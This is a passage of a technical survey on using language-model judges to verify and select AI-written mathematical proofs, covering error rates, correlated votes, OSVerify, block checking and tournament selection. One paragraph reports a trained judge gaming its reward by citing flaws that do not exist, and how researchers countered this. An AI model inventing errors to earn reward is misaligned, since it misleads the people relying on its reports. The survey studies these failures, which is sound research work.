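The ceiling is above zero only if the generator can solve the problem. If it cannot, every candidate that passes is wrong, and more candidates only give the verifier more chances to err. At a false pass rate of 1%, much lower than any measured above on a large set of proofs, the chance that 128 invalid candidates all fail is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, so there is a 72% chance that at least one wrong proof passes. Bringing this below 5% would require a false pass rate of about 0.04%. Each time the number of candidates doubles, the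 false pass rate must roughly halve to keep the chance the same.

Generating more candidates can make the results less trustworthy over a collection of problems. Suppose a generator can solve three of 100 open problems. On those three, 10% of its candidates are valid, and on the other 97, none are. The verifier rejects 5% of valid proofs and passes 1% of invalid ones. With one candidate per problem, about 22% of the proofs that pass are valid. With 128 per problem, and one randomly chosen pass submitted for each, about 73 problems appear to be solved, but fewer than three of the submitted proofs, or about 4%, are valid. A few dozen candidates per problem are enough for the three solvable problems, and after that, almost all the problems that newly appear solved are among the other 97.

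A pass that comes only after many failures is weaker evidence that a solution is correct than an early pass. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?*, using small language models on mathematics problems. Human experts re-examined solutions that had passed an automatic verifier and found that 28% were wrong on problems where a pass had taken two attempts, 35% where it had taken three or four, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses, which reach the right answer through broken logic. Two language models that repeated the experts' check found at most about half as many wrong solutions, so a team that relies on a model for this check may badly underestimate how many wrong solutions have passed.

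If a false pass does harm, it can be best to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a fixed value and each false pass a penalty. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was large enough, the best number for a weak model was zero.

These calculations all treat the verifier's error rates as fixed, but those rates also depend on who wrote the candidates. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models evidently make errors that tests are less likely to catch. But they also write fewer wrong programs on such tasks, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is more likely to be correct if a stronger model wrote it. On an open problem, a stronger model may not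 make up for its harder-to-catch errors in this way, because even the best generator's base rate can stay near zero. If the share of wrong proofs that a verifier accepts also rose from 1.5% to 31%, then at a base rate of 1% a reader would have to read about 33 proofs for each valid one, up from under 3. A TNR measured on proofs from older models may therefore be of little use for proofs from newer ones.

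### Asking for more judgments

Another remedy is to judge each candidate proof several times. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that among invalid proofs, one judgment of a proof doesn't help predict the next.

Suppose each judgment passes 42% of invalid proofs and rejects 5% of valid ones. If errors are independent, requiring a proof to pass five judgments lets through 1.3% of invalid proofs (0.42⁵) and 77% of valid ones (0.95⁵). If 1% of candidates are valid, a reader then reads on average fewer than 3 accepted proofs per valid one, compared with 45 after a single judgment. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that with independent verifiers, the share of errors among accepted answers shrinks exponentially as the number of verifiers grows.

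Suppose that 10% of invalid proofs contain an error that every judgment misses, while judgments on the rest remain independent. A single judgment still passes 42% of invalid proofs overall. The table compares the two cases at a base rate of 1%.

| Judgments required to pass | Valid proofs kept | Readings if errors are independent | Readings if 10% of invalid proofs always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
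| 1 | 95% | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 86% | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 2.7 | 14 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.0 | 18 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.0 | 29 |

When the judgments share errors, the number of readings per valid proof falls until the fifth judgment and then rises, because further judgments reject more valid proofs but hardly any more invalid ones. A more lenient voting rule could hold the false negative rate at 5%, but a reader would still need at least 11 readings per valid proof because some invalid proofs always pass.

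A majority vote rejects fewer valid proofs, but it amplifies whichever verdict most judgments favour. If each judgment independently passes 60% of invalid proofs, a majority of nine passes 73% of them. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the maximum success rate exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

Both outcomes occur in data from eight language-model judges. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. If 1% of the answers were right, a reader would have to read 55 accepted answers for each right one with one call, and 56 with nine. On graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut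 the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted more of the right ones. With 64 candidates, success rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The errors of any two had an average correlation, φ, of 0.39, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

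k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

These nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/φ, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adding weaker judges with different errors only partly helps. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and the three leading models to only 1.4, but the majority vote of the three was right slightly more often (93.3% against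 91.5%).

There is less direct evidence on proofs, but it agrees. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested plain language-model judges three times on 21 proofs and found that their failures were consistent, "not artifacts of sampling noise". When Nie and colleagues raised the number of judgments per solution from 16 to 64 and held the FNR at 5%, the TNR stayed at about 36% on the research-level solutions and fell slightly on the Putnam ones. Extra judgments only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge rejects a given proof. If it rejects some invalid proofs no more often than valid ones, more judgments won't separate them, and the judge has to examine the proofs in a different way.

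## How language models judge a single proof

Methods for judging a proof with a language model range from asking it one question about the whole proof to proposing specific errors and checking each one. The more elaborate methods reject many more invalid proofs at the same false negative rate, though the results are weaker on research mathematics than on competition problems.

### One verdict on the whole proof

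The simplest method is to put the problem and the candidate proof into one prompt and ask the model whether the proof is valid. The model returns some reasoning and a verdict of pass or reject. Kong and colleagues used this method when they measured a TNR of 73.3% for GPT-5.5 and 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

A judge can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, so these figures overstate how often the models found the flaw. Experts had marked where each invalid proof fails, and Kong and colleagues did a second count that included only rejections where the judge's explanation agreed with the experts'. On this count, GPT-5.5's TNR fell to 55.1%, and the average over eleven models fell by 12.3 percentage points. A wrong explanation doesn't help repair a proof, and a judge that was right by luck may accept the next proof with the same flaw. The reason for a rejection may not matter to a specialist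 who only wants fewer proofs to read.

A model's skill at writing proofs is a poor guide to its skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at proving undergraduate theorems (59% against 54%), but DeepSeek rejected 70.6% of invalid proofs, nearly twice the share that Claude rejected. DeepSeek also rejected about six times as many valid proofs as Claude did.

Judges that give marks instead of verdicts also tend to be lenient. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. Seven language models graded the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts had refined. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed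 67.7%. Newer models have since replaced all seven judges, but Kong and colleagues' results from July show that the leniency persists.

### The share of votes against a proof

If a judge gives a single verdict on each proof and rejects 8% of valid proofs, a user who can tolerate only 5% has no way to adjust it. With several votes per proof, the user can change the share of votes against a proof required to reject it.

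On the 94 research-level solutions that Nie and colleagues used, the model gpt-oss-120b rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions when it gave a single verdict on each, so single verdicts were unusable with a 5% limit on such errors. With 16 votes per solution, the model met that limit and rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions. With a 10% limit, single verdicts were usable too, and the model rejected 43.3% of the invalid solutions with them, compared with 48.8% with voting. Voting helped here mostly because it lets the user choose a threshold.

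A common way to compare scores without fixing a threshold is the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid proof gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every invalid proof above every valid one has an AUROC of 1. On the research-level solutions, 15 votes by gpt-oss-120b on the whole proof gave 0.68, which means the valid proof got the higher rejection score in roughly a third of pairs.

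### Rejecting on a single objection

Majority voting works badly when errors are hard to spot. Suppose each reading of an invalid proof has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the readings are independent, a majority of nine will find it only 2% of the time, but at least one of the nine will find it 87% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore reject a proof as soon as one reading reports an error. However, each extra reading also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof.

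The simplest version of pessimistic verification checks the whole proof repeatedly. A progressive version, which worked best, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With n rounds it needs at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, three rounds raised the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but also raised the share of valid proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%. If 1% of candidates were valid, a reader would have to read about 22 accepted proofs to find each valid one, instead of 38.

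Some of the apparent false rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reread 20 solutions that human graders had marked as fully correct and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another nine had minor errors, and only two of the objections were baseless. With the much smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A strong judge's measured FNR may be too high because some of the proofs that graders marked as correct contain errors.

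Mislabelled proofs do not explain every failure of the pessimistic rule. When Nie and colleagues rejected any solution that failed at least one of 16 checks, both of their judges wrongly rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions to Putnam problems. Those were the official solutions, which are unlikely to be wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the same rule rejected 82.9% of invalid solutions and no valid ones on Hard2Verify, a set of AI-written solutions to competition problems. The results may differ because official solutions are terse and leave more steps for a judge to object to.

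### Checking a proof in blocks

Language models tend to perform worse as the text they must consider gets longer, which is a problem when they check a thirty-page proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep each check short. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks in ordinary mathematical language. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, and names any other blocks it uses. No block may depend on itself, even through other blocks, because that would make the argument circular.

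The model then checks each block separately. When a block relies on other blocks, the model takes their conclusions as given but must confirm that their premises hold where they are used. Another call collects the reported errors and decides which matter, according to how strict the user wants to be. The procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

A solution to an olympiad problem shows how this rewriting can help. One proposition proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That does not follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements were some distance apart in the original text, but the rewriting put them together for the check of the lemma, which made the mismatch easy to find.

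Rewriting can introduce or remove an error, so the blocks may not represent the original proof. An optional step compares the two versions and patches any differences, but a language model does this too, so the versions may still differ. Still, asking for a single verdict on the rewritten proof worked better than asking for one on the original, so clearer writing accounts for part of the gain.

Barkallah and colleagues also built a test from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each of 39 AI-written solutions. Barkallah and colleagues dropped the solutions from one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept the rest only if all referees agreed on them. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with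 the passage where it occurs and an explanation of what is wrong. GPT-5.5 also assessed the judges' answers, and a judge got credit for an error only if it gave the right reason.

One run of the block method, also using GPT-5.5, found 66% of the errors, and 77% of the errors it reported were on the list. A direct check of the whole proof found 54%, and 76% of the errors it reported were on the list. More runs raised the share of errors found to 71% for the block method but barely changed it for the direct check. With only 24 errors, the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors, which is weak evidence by itself, but the block method also found more of the known errors in a larger set of research papers.

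*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes another system that checks individual steps. In a research-level test, the system reportedly rejected all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones. This sample is also small. A system that rejects 74% of invalid proofs on average would reject all ten about one time in twenty.

### Training a model to judge

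The methods described so far use general-purpose models. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge proofs, but this requires many proofs with reliable labels, and having experts label them is slow and expensive.

For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models label most of the training data. They kept a proof only if five judgments from these models agreed, and people checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and generator. They dropped any combination where people disagreed too often with the models' labels. In the remaining combinations, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked. This process produced 20,904 training examples with less than a twelfth of the human effort of labelling them all by hand.

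Training then rewarded the judge when its verdict matched the label. This raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people. For the smallest, with 8 billion, the published figures imply that the TNR rose from about 44% to 57%, while the FNR stayed near 10%. The training therefore made the judge better at finding errors, not just more likely to reject proofs. A weakness of the labelling method is that it removes the proofs on which models disagree, which are often the most instructive, and keeps any invalid proof that all three models accept.

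Rewarding only the verdict also lets a judge invent errors. If an expert gave a proof a low score, the judge can earn full reward by giving the same score and citing a flaw that does not exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while training *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model that both writes and judges proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The judge's reward was initially 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s the expert's, if its answer had the right format.

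To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second judge on expert ratings of the first judge's reports. It assesses whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the original reward by this assessment, so that an invented error could cancel the reward for a correct score. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

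With both judges, the system could label new proofs by itself. It generated many reports on each proof, and the second judge checked every reported error. If the second judge confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no report contained a confirmed error, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced the experts' labels.

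Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported error is easier for a model than finding one. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify on the same idea.

### Proposing errors and then confirming them

OSVerify judges a candidate proof in four steps:

1. A language model splits the proof into two parts at a suitable place, then splits each part again. With two levels of splitting there are up to seven pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters. The model can stop earlier if a piece is too simple to divide.
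2. For each piece, the model receives the problem, the full proof and the piece to concentrate on. It lists any errors it suspects, saying where each one is and why it might invalidate the proof. The system merges identical suggestions.
3. For each proposed error, the model is asked 16 times whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. It sees the problem and the full proof each time.
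4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error received, or zero if there were no proposals. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the model proposes three errors, which get 2, 5 and 14 "substantial" votes out of 16. The proof's score is the highest of these, 14/16, so a threshold of 12/16 would reject it. The average would be only 7/16, because the two weak objections would dilute the serious one. Taking the highest score makes sense because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

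A single objection is enough to reject a proof in pessimistic verification, but not in OSVerify. Its first two steps can therefore suggest possible errors freely, and the votes filter out those that are imaginary or harmless.

#### Why a named error is easier to judge

Finding an error requires searching every step of a proof, including the steps that look routine, while confirming a suspected error only requires answering a specific question about one passage.

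In one Hard2Verify problem, for example, a large rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. One solution includes the false claim that the smaller rectangles must then form parallel strips, and the experts who labelled the set accepted it. Suppose the top half of the large rectangle is one piece and a vertical cut divides the bottom half into two. The top of the cut is a corner of both lower pieces but lies in the middle of the upper piece's side, so the three pieces share no corner, yet they are not parallel strips. A reader who knows which claim to doubt can confirm this with a quick sketch.

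Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on the research-level solutions. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged named errors. For named errors, the AUROC is the chance that a substantial error gets more "substantial" votes than a minor or imaginary one.

The two results are not quite comparable because people labelled the whole proofs, while GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger language model, labelled the named errors. The 0.90 also does not measure how well OSVerify finds errors. If OSVerify never proposes the fatal error in an invalid proof, no number of votes on other errors will reveal it.

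#### Results against voting

The main test used three sets of solutions. The Putnam set has 50 official solutions and 58 invalid ones written by AI. Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid AI-written solutions, after Nie and colleagues relabelled five that experts had wrongly called valid. The research-level set, from First Proof, has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions by people and AI systems.

The table shows the TNR, in percent, at three limits on the FNR. In each cell, the first number is for 16 votes on the whole proof and the second is for OSVerify. A zero means no useful threshold met the limit.

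| Solutions | Model | FNR limit 0% | FNR limit 5% | FNR limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | gpt-oss-120b | 0 → 0 | 38.4 → 70.4 | 45.5 → 77.9 |
| Putnam | GPT-5-mini | 28.5 → 72.1 | 58.1 → 82.9 | 75.4 → 86.6 |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 60.9 → 83.2 | 69.2 → 84.7 | 75.6 → 84.7 |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5-mini | 82.9 → 85.7 | 82.9 → 85.7 | 82.9 → 85.7 |
| Research-level | gpt-oss-120b | 29.5 → 50.4 | 35.9 → 58.0 | 48.8 → 60.8 |
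| Research-level | GPT-5-mini | 19.1 → 33.9 | 42.6 → 60.0 | 49.2 → 65.4 |

OSVerify does better than voting in every cell except one, where both methods fail. Extra computation does not explain the gain. At a 5% limit, gpt-oss-120b rejected 41.4% of invalid Putnam solutions by voting and 86.2% with OSVerify when both methods could use about 128,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per solution.

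Nie and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b on 1,687 examples to judge named errors. At a limit of 0%, the training raised the TNR on Putnam solutions from 0% to 85.8%. At a limit of 5%, it raised the research-level TNR from 58.0% to 62.3%. It slightly lowered the results on Hard2Verify, where the untrained model already caught almost every invalid solution for which it had proposed a real error.

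The 0% column is the least reliable. It means only that OSVerify rejected none of the 35 valid solutions in the test, and a judge with a true FNR of 8% would do the same about one time in twenty. The 5% limit allows just one rejection, so a single unusual proof can change the result a great deal.

All the thresholds in the table were chosen on the test solutions, which favours both methods. When Nie and colleagues instead set them on separate Putnam solutions, with a target FNR of 10%, voting rejected 17 of the 58 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47. Both methods rejected fewer than 10% of the valid ones.

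Both judges are deliberately weak models, so the percentages do not show how well the best current models would perform. A stronger model might find more errors in a single reading and gain less from OSVerify, or it might propose better errors and gain just as much.

OSVerify can also use other methods to propose errors. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues combined its voting step with the block method and gpt-oss-120b. At a 5% limit, the combination rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions, compared with 84.7% for OSVerify alone. Rewriting a proof and confirming specific errors evidently help in different ways.

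### Grading olympiad solutions

A judge may perform much better when it can compare a proof with a known solution. To measure this, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose specific numbers of points (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026). Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

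The study measures agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76 and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions.

Even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 language models tested reached 0.70. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached only 0.53. This result matters more for open problems, which have no known solution.

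Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by having a model argue for each possible grade and then rate how fair the arguments were. Their method, MABGrader, collects more ratings for the grades that look promising or uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 grades to 0.63 with MABGrader, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 0.30 to 0.57. As with OSVerify, the model does better when it assesses a specific proposal. But MABGrader needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot judge a proof of an open problem.

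These numbers are not directly comparable with TNRs, because a judge may identify a proof as invalid and still give it the wrong partial credit. In addition, the errors were planted in otherwise correct solutions, and a generator's own errors may differ.

### What judges miss

Judges often fail to notice that a proof is missing a step. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 invalid proofs in their test by type of error. Of these, 57% had incomplete reasoning, 28% relied on a made-up result and 16% used an unjustified assumption. Before training, their smallest judge caught 43% of the incomplete proofs, 41% of those with made-up results and 53% of those with unjustified assumptions. After training, it caught 57%, 56% and 62%.

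One reason may be that a language model fills gaps as it reads. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution to a logic puzzle with explicit rules concluded "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The missing rule was among those given, so a human reader might reasonably have accepted the step too. But in a research proof, the missing statement may be false or the hardest part of the problem.

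Models also judge their own proofs too leniently. When Shao and colleagues prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate judge could easily find flaws.

Judging proofs is harder in research mathematics. With eight runs per proof, the block method found around 90% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify. When Barkallah and colleagues tried it on 100 research papers whose authors had later announced corrections, it found only about 60% of the known errors. With its trained judge and a 5% limit on the FNR, OSVerify rejected 89.6% of invalid Putnam solutions and 83.2% of those in Hard2Verify, but only 62.3% of the research-level ones.

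Length is part of the explanation, since research proofs have more places where an error can go unnoticed. They also depend on definitions and theorems from other papers. One First Proof solution gave a wrong definition of a "boundary piece", a technical object in operator algebras. A judge has to know the right definition or look it up to find that error, because checking whether each sentence follows from the last would not reveal it. For this test, Barkallah and colleagues therefore let the judges search the web and told them to check definitions and cited results and to look for counterexamples.

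The choice of method still matters with stronger models. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with leading models to examine a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version that both people and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

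## Choosing one proof from many

A system that has written hundreds of candidate proofs of one statement usually returns only one. It can score every candidate and keep the one with the highest score, compare candidates with each other, or rewrite the promising ones until its judge finds no more faults. All of these methods rely on language-model judges and return the candidate that the judge rates highest, even if it is invalid.

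### Majority voting

When a problem has a final answer, a system can choose without a judge. It solves the problem many times and takes a vote, returning the most common answer. This works when correct attempts agree and mistakes differ. For example, if 40 of 100 attempts give 12 and the other 60 give many different numbers, the system returns 12.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much majority voting helps a small model on school-level word problems. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time and a majority vote 45.5%. But on 77.2% of the problems, at least one of 32 attempts was right, so voting missed many correct answers the model had found. The gap can be wider on harder problems. Iyengar reports that voting over answers from Llama-3-8B levels off near 43% on competition mathematics, although the model finds a correct answer to 98% of the problems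 given enough attempts.

A system can't choose a proof by counting matching answers or matching texts, because every candidate ends with the same statement and hardly any two texts are the same. It could group candidates by approach and choose from the largest group, but an approach may be common because the model keeps making the same mistake, and a single valid proof by an unusual route would be rejected.

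### Scoring every candidate

The most direct substitute is to have a judge score each candidate and keep the highest-scoring one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this on 29 competition problems. OpenAI's model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and experts graded all 464 from 0 to 7. Always picking the best of the 16 would have given an average grade of 4.62. The proofs chosen using a judge that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Those chosen using ProofGrader, which takes the median of five grades on the 0–7 scale, averaged 4.14.

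Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result of the yes-or-no judge to ties. If it passes six candidates, its verdicts don't show which is best. ProofGrader also had a correct solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for an open problem. Without these, the same model chose much worse proofs. It gave weak proofs, which experts had graded 0 to 2, about 1.7 points too many, and strong proofs 0.8 points fewer than with the extra material. The scores of good and bad proofs were therefore closer together.

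A system can also average many judgments of each candidate. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that this improves the choice up to about 32 judgments per proof, after which more judgments don't help. In the paper's tests, the 0–7 scale had no consistent advantage over yes-or-no verdicts. This may not contradict the earlier result, because the average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts is also a finely graded score.

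### Comparing candidates

In *GenSelect*, a language model compares candidates, usually two at a time, and picks the best. In a knockout tournament, each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding a winner among n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons. A full tournament compares every pair and picks the candidate with the most wins, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With 16 candidates, the knockout takes 15 comparisons and the full tournament takes 120.

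Evidence is mixed on whether comparing proofs works better than scoring them. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of about 5,000 AI-written proofs graded by people, includes a test in which o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and then chose among them. Comparison methods found a valid proof about 10 percentage points more often than scoring did. Scoring stopped improving after five candidates, while comparison kept improving. Ma and colleagues found the opposite, with ProofGrader outperforming both kinds of tournament.

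Mahdavi and colleagues repeated both tests with two other models and found no consistent winner. They also point out how little data there is. In the set of 29 problems, each problem accounts for 3.4 percentage points of the result, and only 14 have any correct proof among their 16 candidates.

A knockout takes relatively few comparisons, but a single mistake can eliminate the only valid proof. Suppose one of 256 candidates is valid and the judge prefers it to an invalid one 90% of the time. The valid proof has to win eight comparisons in a row, and if the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 43% chance of doing so. Showing the judge more candidates at once does not avoid the problem. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of AI research agents, found them less accurate at picking the one sound piece of work from a set than at comparing it with a single alternative.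 Their accuracy fell most when they had to read long records of each agent's steps.

Asking the judge more specific questions may make each comparison more reliable. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which the judge compares two candidates on several named aspects, and a vote across the aspects decides the winner. This worked better than asking which candidate was better overall.

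### Combining a knockout with scoring

Mahdavi and colleagues propose using the knockout only to shorten the list. Their method generates many candidates, runs knockout rounds until a few remain, has a judge score each one repeatedly, and returns the one with the highest average score. The table shows how many model calls each method needs to choose among 256 candidates.

| Method | Model calls |
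|---|---|
| Knockout to a single winner | 255 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 judgments of each | 752 |
| 32 judgments of every candidate | 8,192 |
| Comparison of every pair | 32,640 |

The valid proof in the earlier example now has to win only four comparisons to reach the last 16, and it has a 66% chance of doing so. The method also takes much less computation. Mahdavi and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 tokens per response, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments on one set of proofs averaged about 17,000. At that length, scoring 16 finalists 32 times each takes about 9 million tokens, while scoring all 256 candidates that many times would take about 138 million.

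On questions with final answers, the combination matched or beat GenSelect alone and clearly beat majority voting. It answered every question correctly in eight runs of the 2025 AIME, an American competition. The evidence on proofs is much thinner. Mahdavi and colleagues tried the 256-candidate version on one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that gpt-oss-120b can barely solve. The method chose a valid proof half the time, while a GenSelect baseline that used less computation never did.

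### Rewriting candidates after criticism

If every candidate is invalid, even a perfect choice returns an invalid proof. Many systems therefore use the judge's objections to write new candidates. Shao and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 to both write and judge proofs. The system starts with 64 proofs and judges each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and selects eight judgments of each, preferably ones that report a problem. It writes a new proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its judgments, which gives 512 new proofs per round. The system stops when a proof passes all 64 judgments, or after 16 rounds.

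On the 2024 Putnam competition, experts gave the resulting proofs 118 of 120 points. The problems the system solved completely were the ones whose proofs had passed all 64 judgments, so on competition problems, unanimous approval was a good sign that a proof was correct, even when the model was judging its own work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a similar loop in Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics built on Google's Gemini Deep Think.

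A loop that runs for days also needs to store intermediate results, and errors can enter there. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records everything such a system did in three runs on an open problem, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The system saved lemmas from its proofs and from the judges' reviews to use in later attempts. Of the 93 lemmas it saved, 24 came from arguments the judges had rejected, and the system stored them without the objections, so a later proof could use a refuted claim as if it were established.

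### A system that won olympiad gold

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that competed officially in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system uses three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained further on examples of proofs and judgments, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for proofs that a judge scores highly. It has no proof checker and no internet access.

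For most of their experiments, Moshkov and colleagues used a simpler design in which one version of the model does everything. It writes 128 proofs and judges each one up to 64 times. The program discards judgments whose score it cannot read. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 judgments remain and all give full marks. If it accepts none, the model rewrites each of the best 32 proofs four times, and the search continues for up to eight rounds.

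The rule about unreadable judgments can stop a system from accepting any proof. The system that Xu and colleagues studied accepted a proof only if three models approved it, and it counted a failed or unreadable reply as a refusal. In 10 of 12 cases, at least one model gave no usable reply, so the system could not have accepted any proof, however good, and it reported no error.

At the olympiad, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Each of the two specially trained versions then judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times. If the system accepted none, it took up to 16 of the best proofs, added up to eight critiques to each, and had all three versions rewrite the proofs, producing 192 new ones per round.

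A problem could have up to three accepted proofs, one from each version. The system graded each accepted proof 48 times on the 0–7 scale and submitted the one with the highest average. If the search ended with no accepted proof, the system submitted the highest-scoring proof it had found.

It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where the system was still searching when time ran out. The whole run used about 2.3 billion tokens. When Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the contest, it found a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially graded at 4 of 7. Its solution to Problem 3 did not improve.

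Trying different models helped more than making more attempts with one. On 30 test problems, 128 first-round attempts by the reinforcement-trained version led to accepted proofs for 13 problems, and 256 attempts led to accepted proofs for 14. Replacing the second 128 attempts with 64 longer ones by the example-trained version used about as many tokens and led to accepted proofs for 15. The total score of the best available proofs also rose more, from 139 to 159 out of 210 points.

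#### Why the system demands unanimity

Moshkov and colleagues compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from the test run. A jury of three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, decided which proofs were valid.

| Judges | Full marks required | False pass rate | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
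| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

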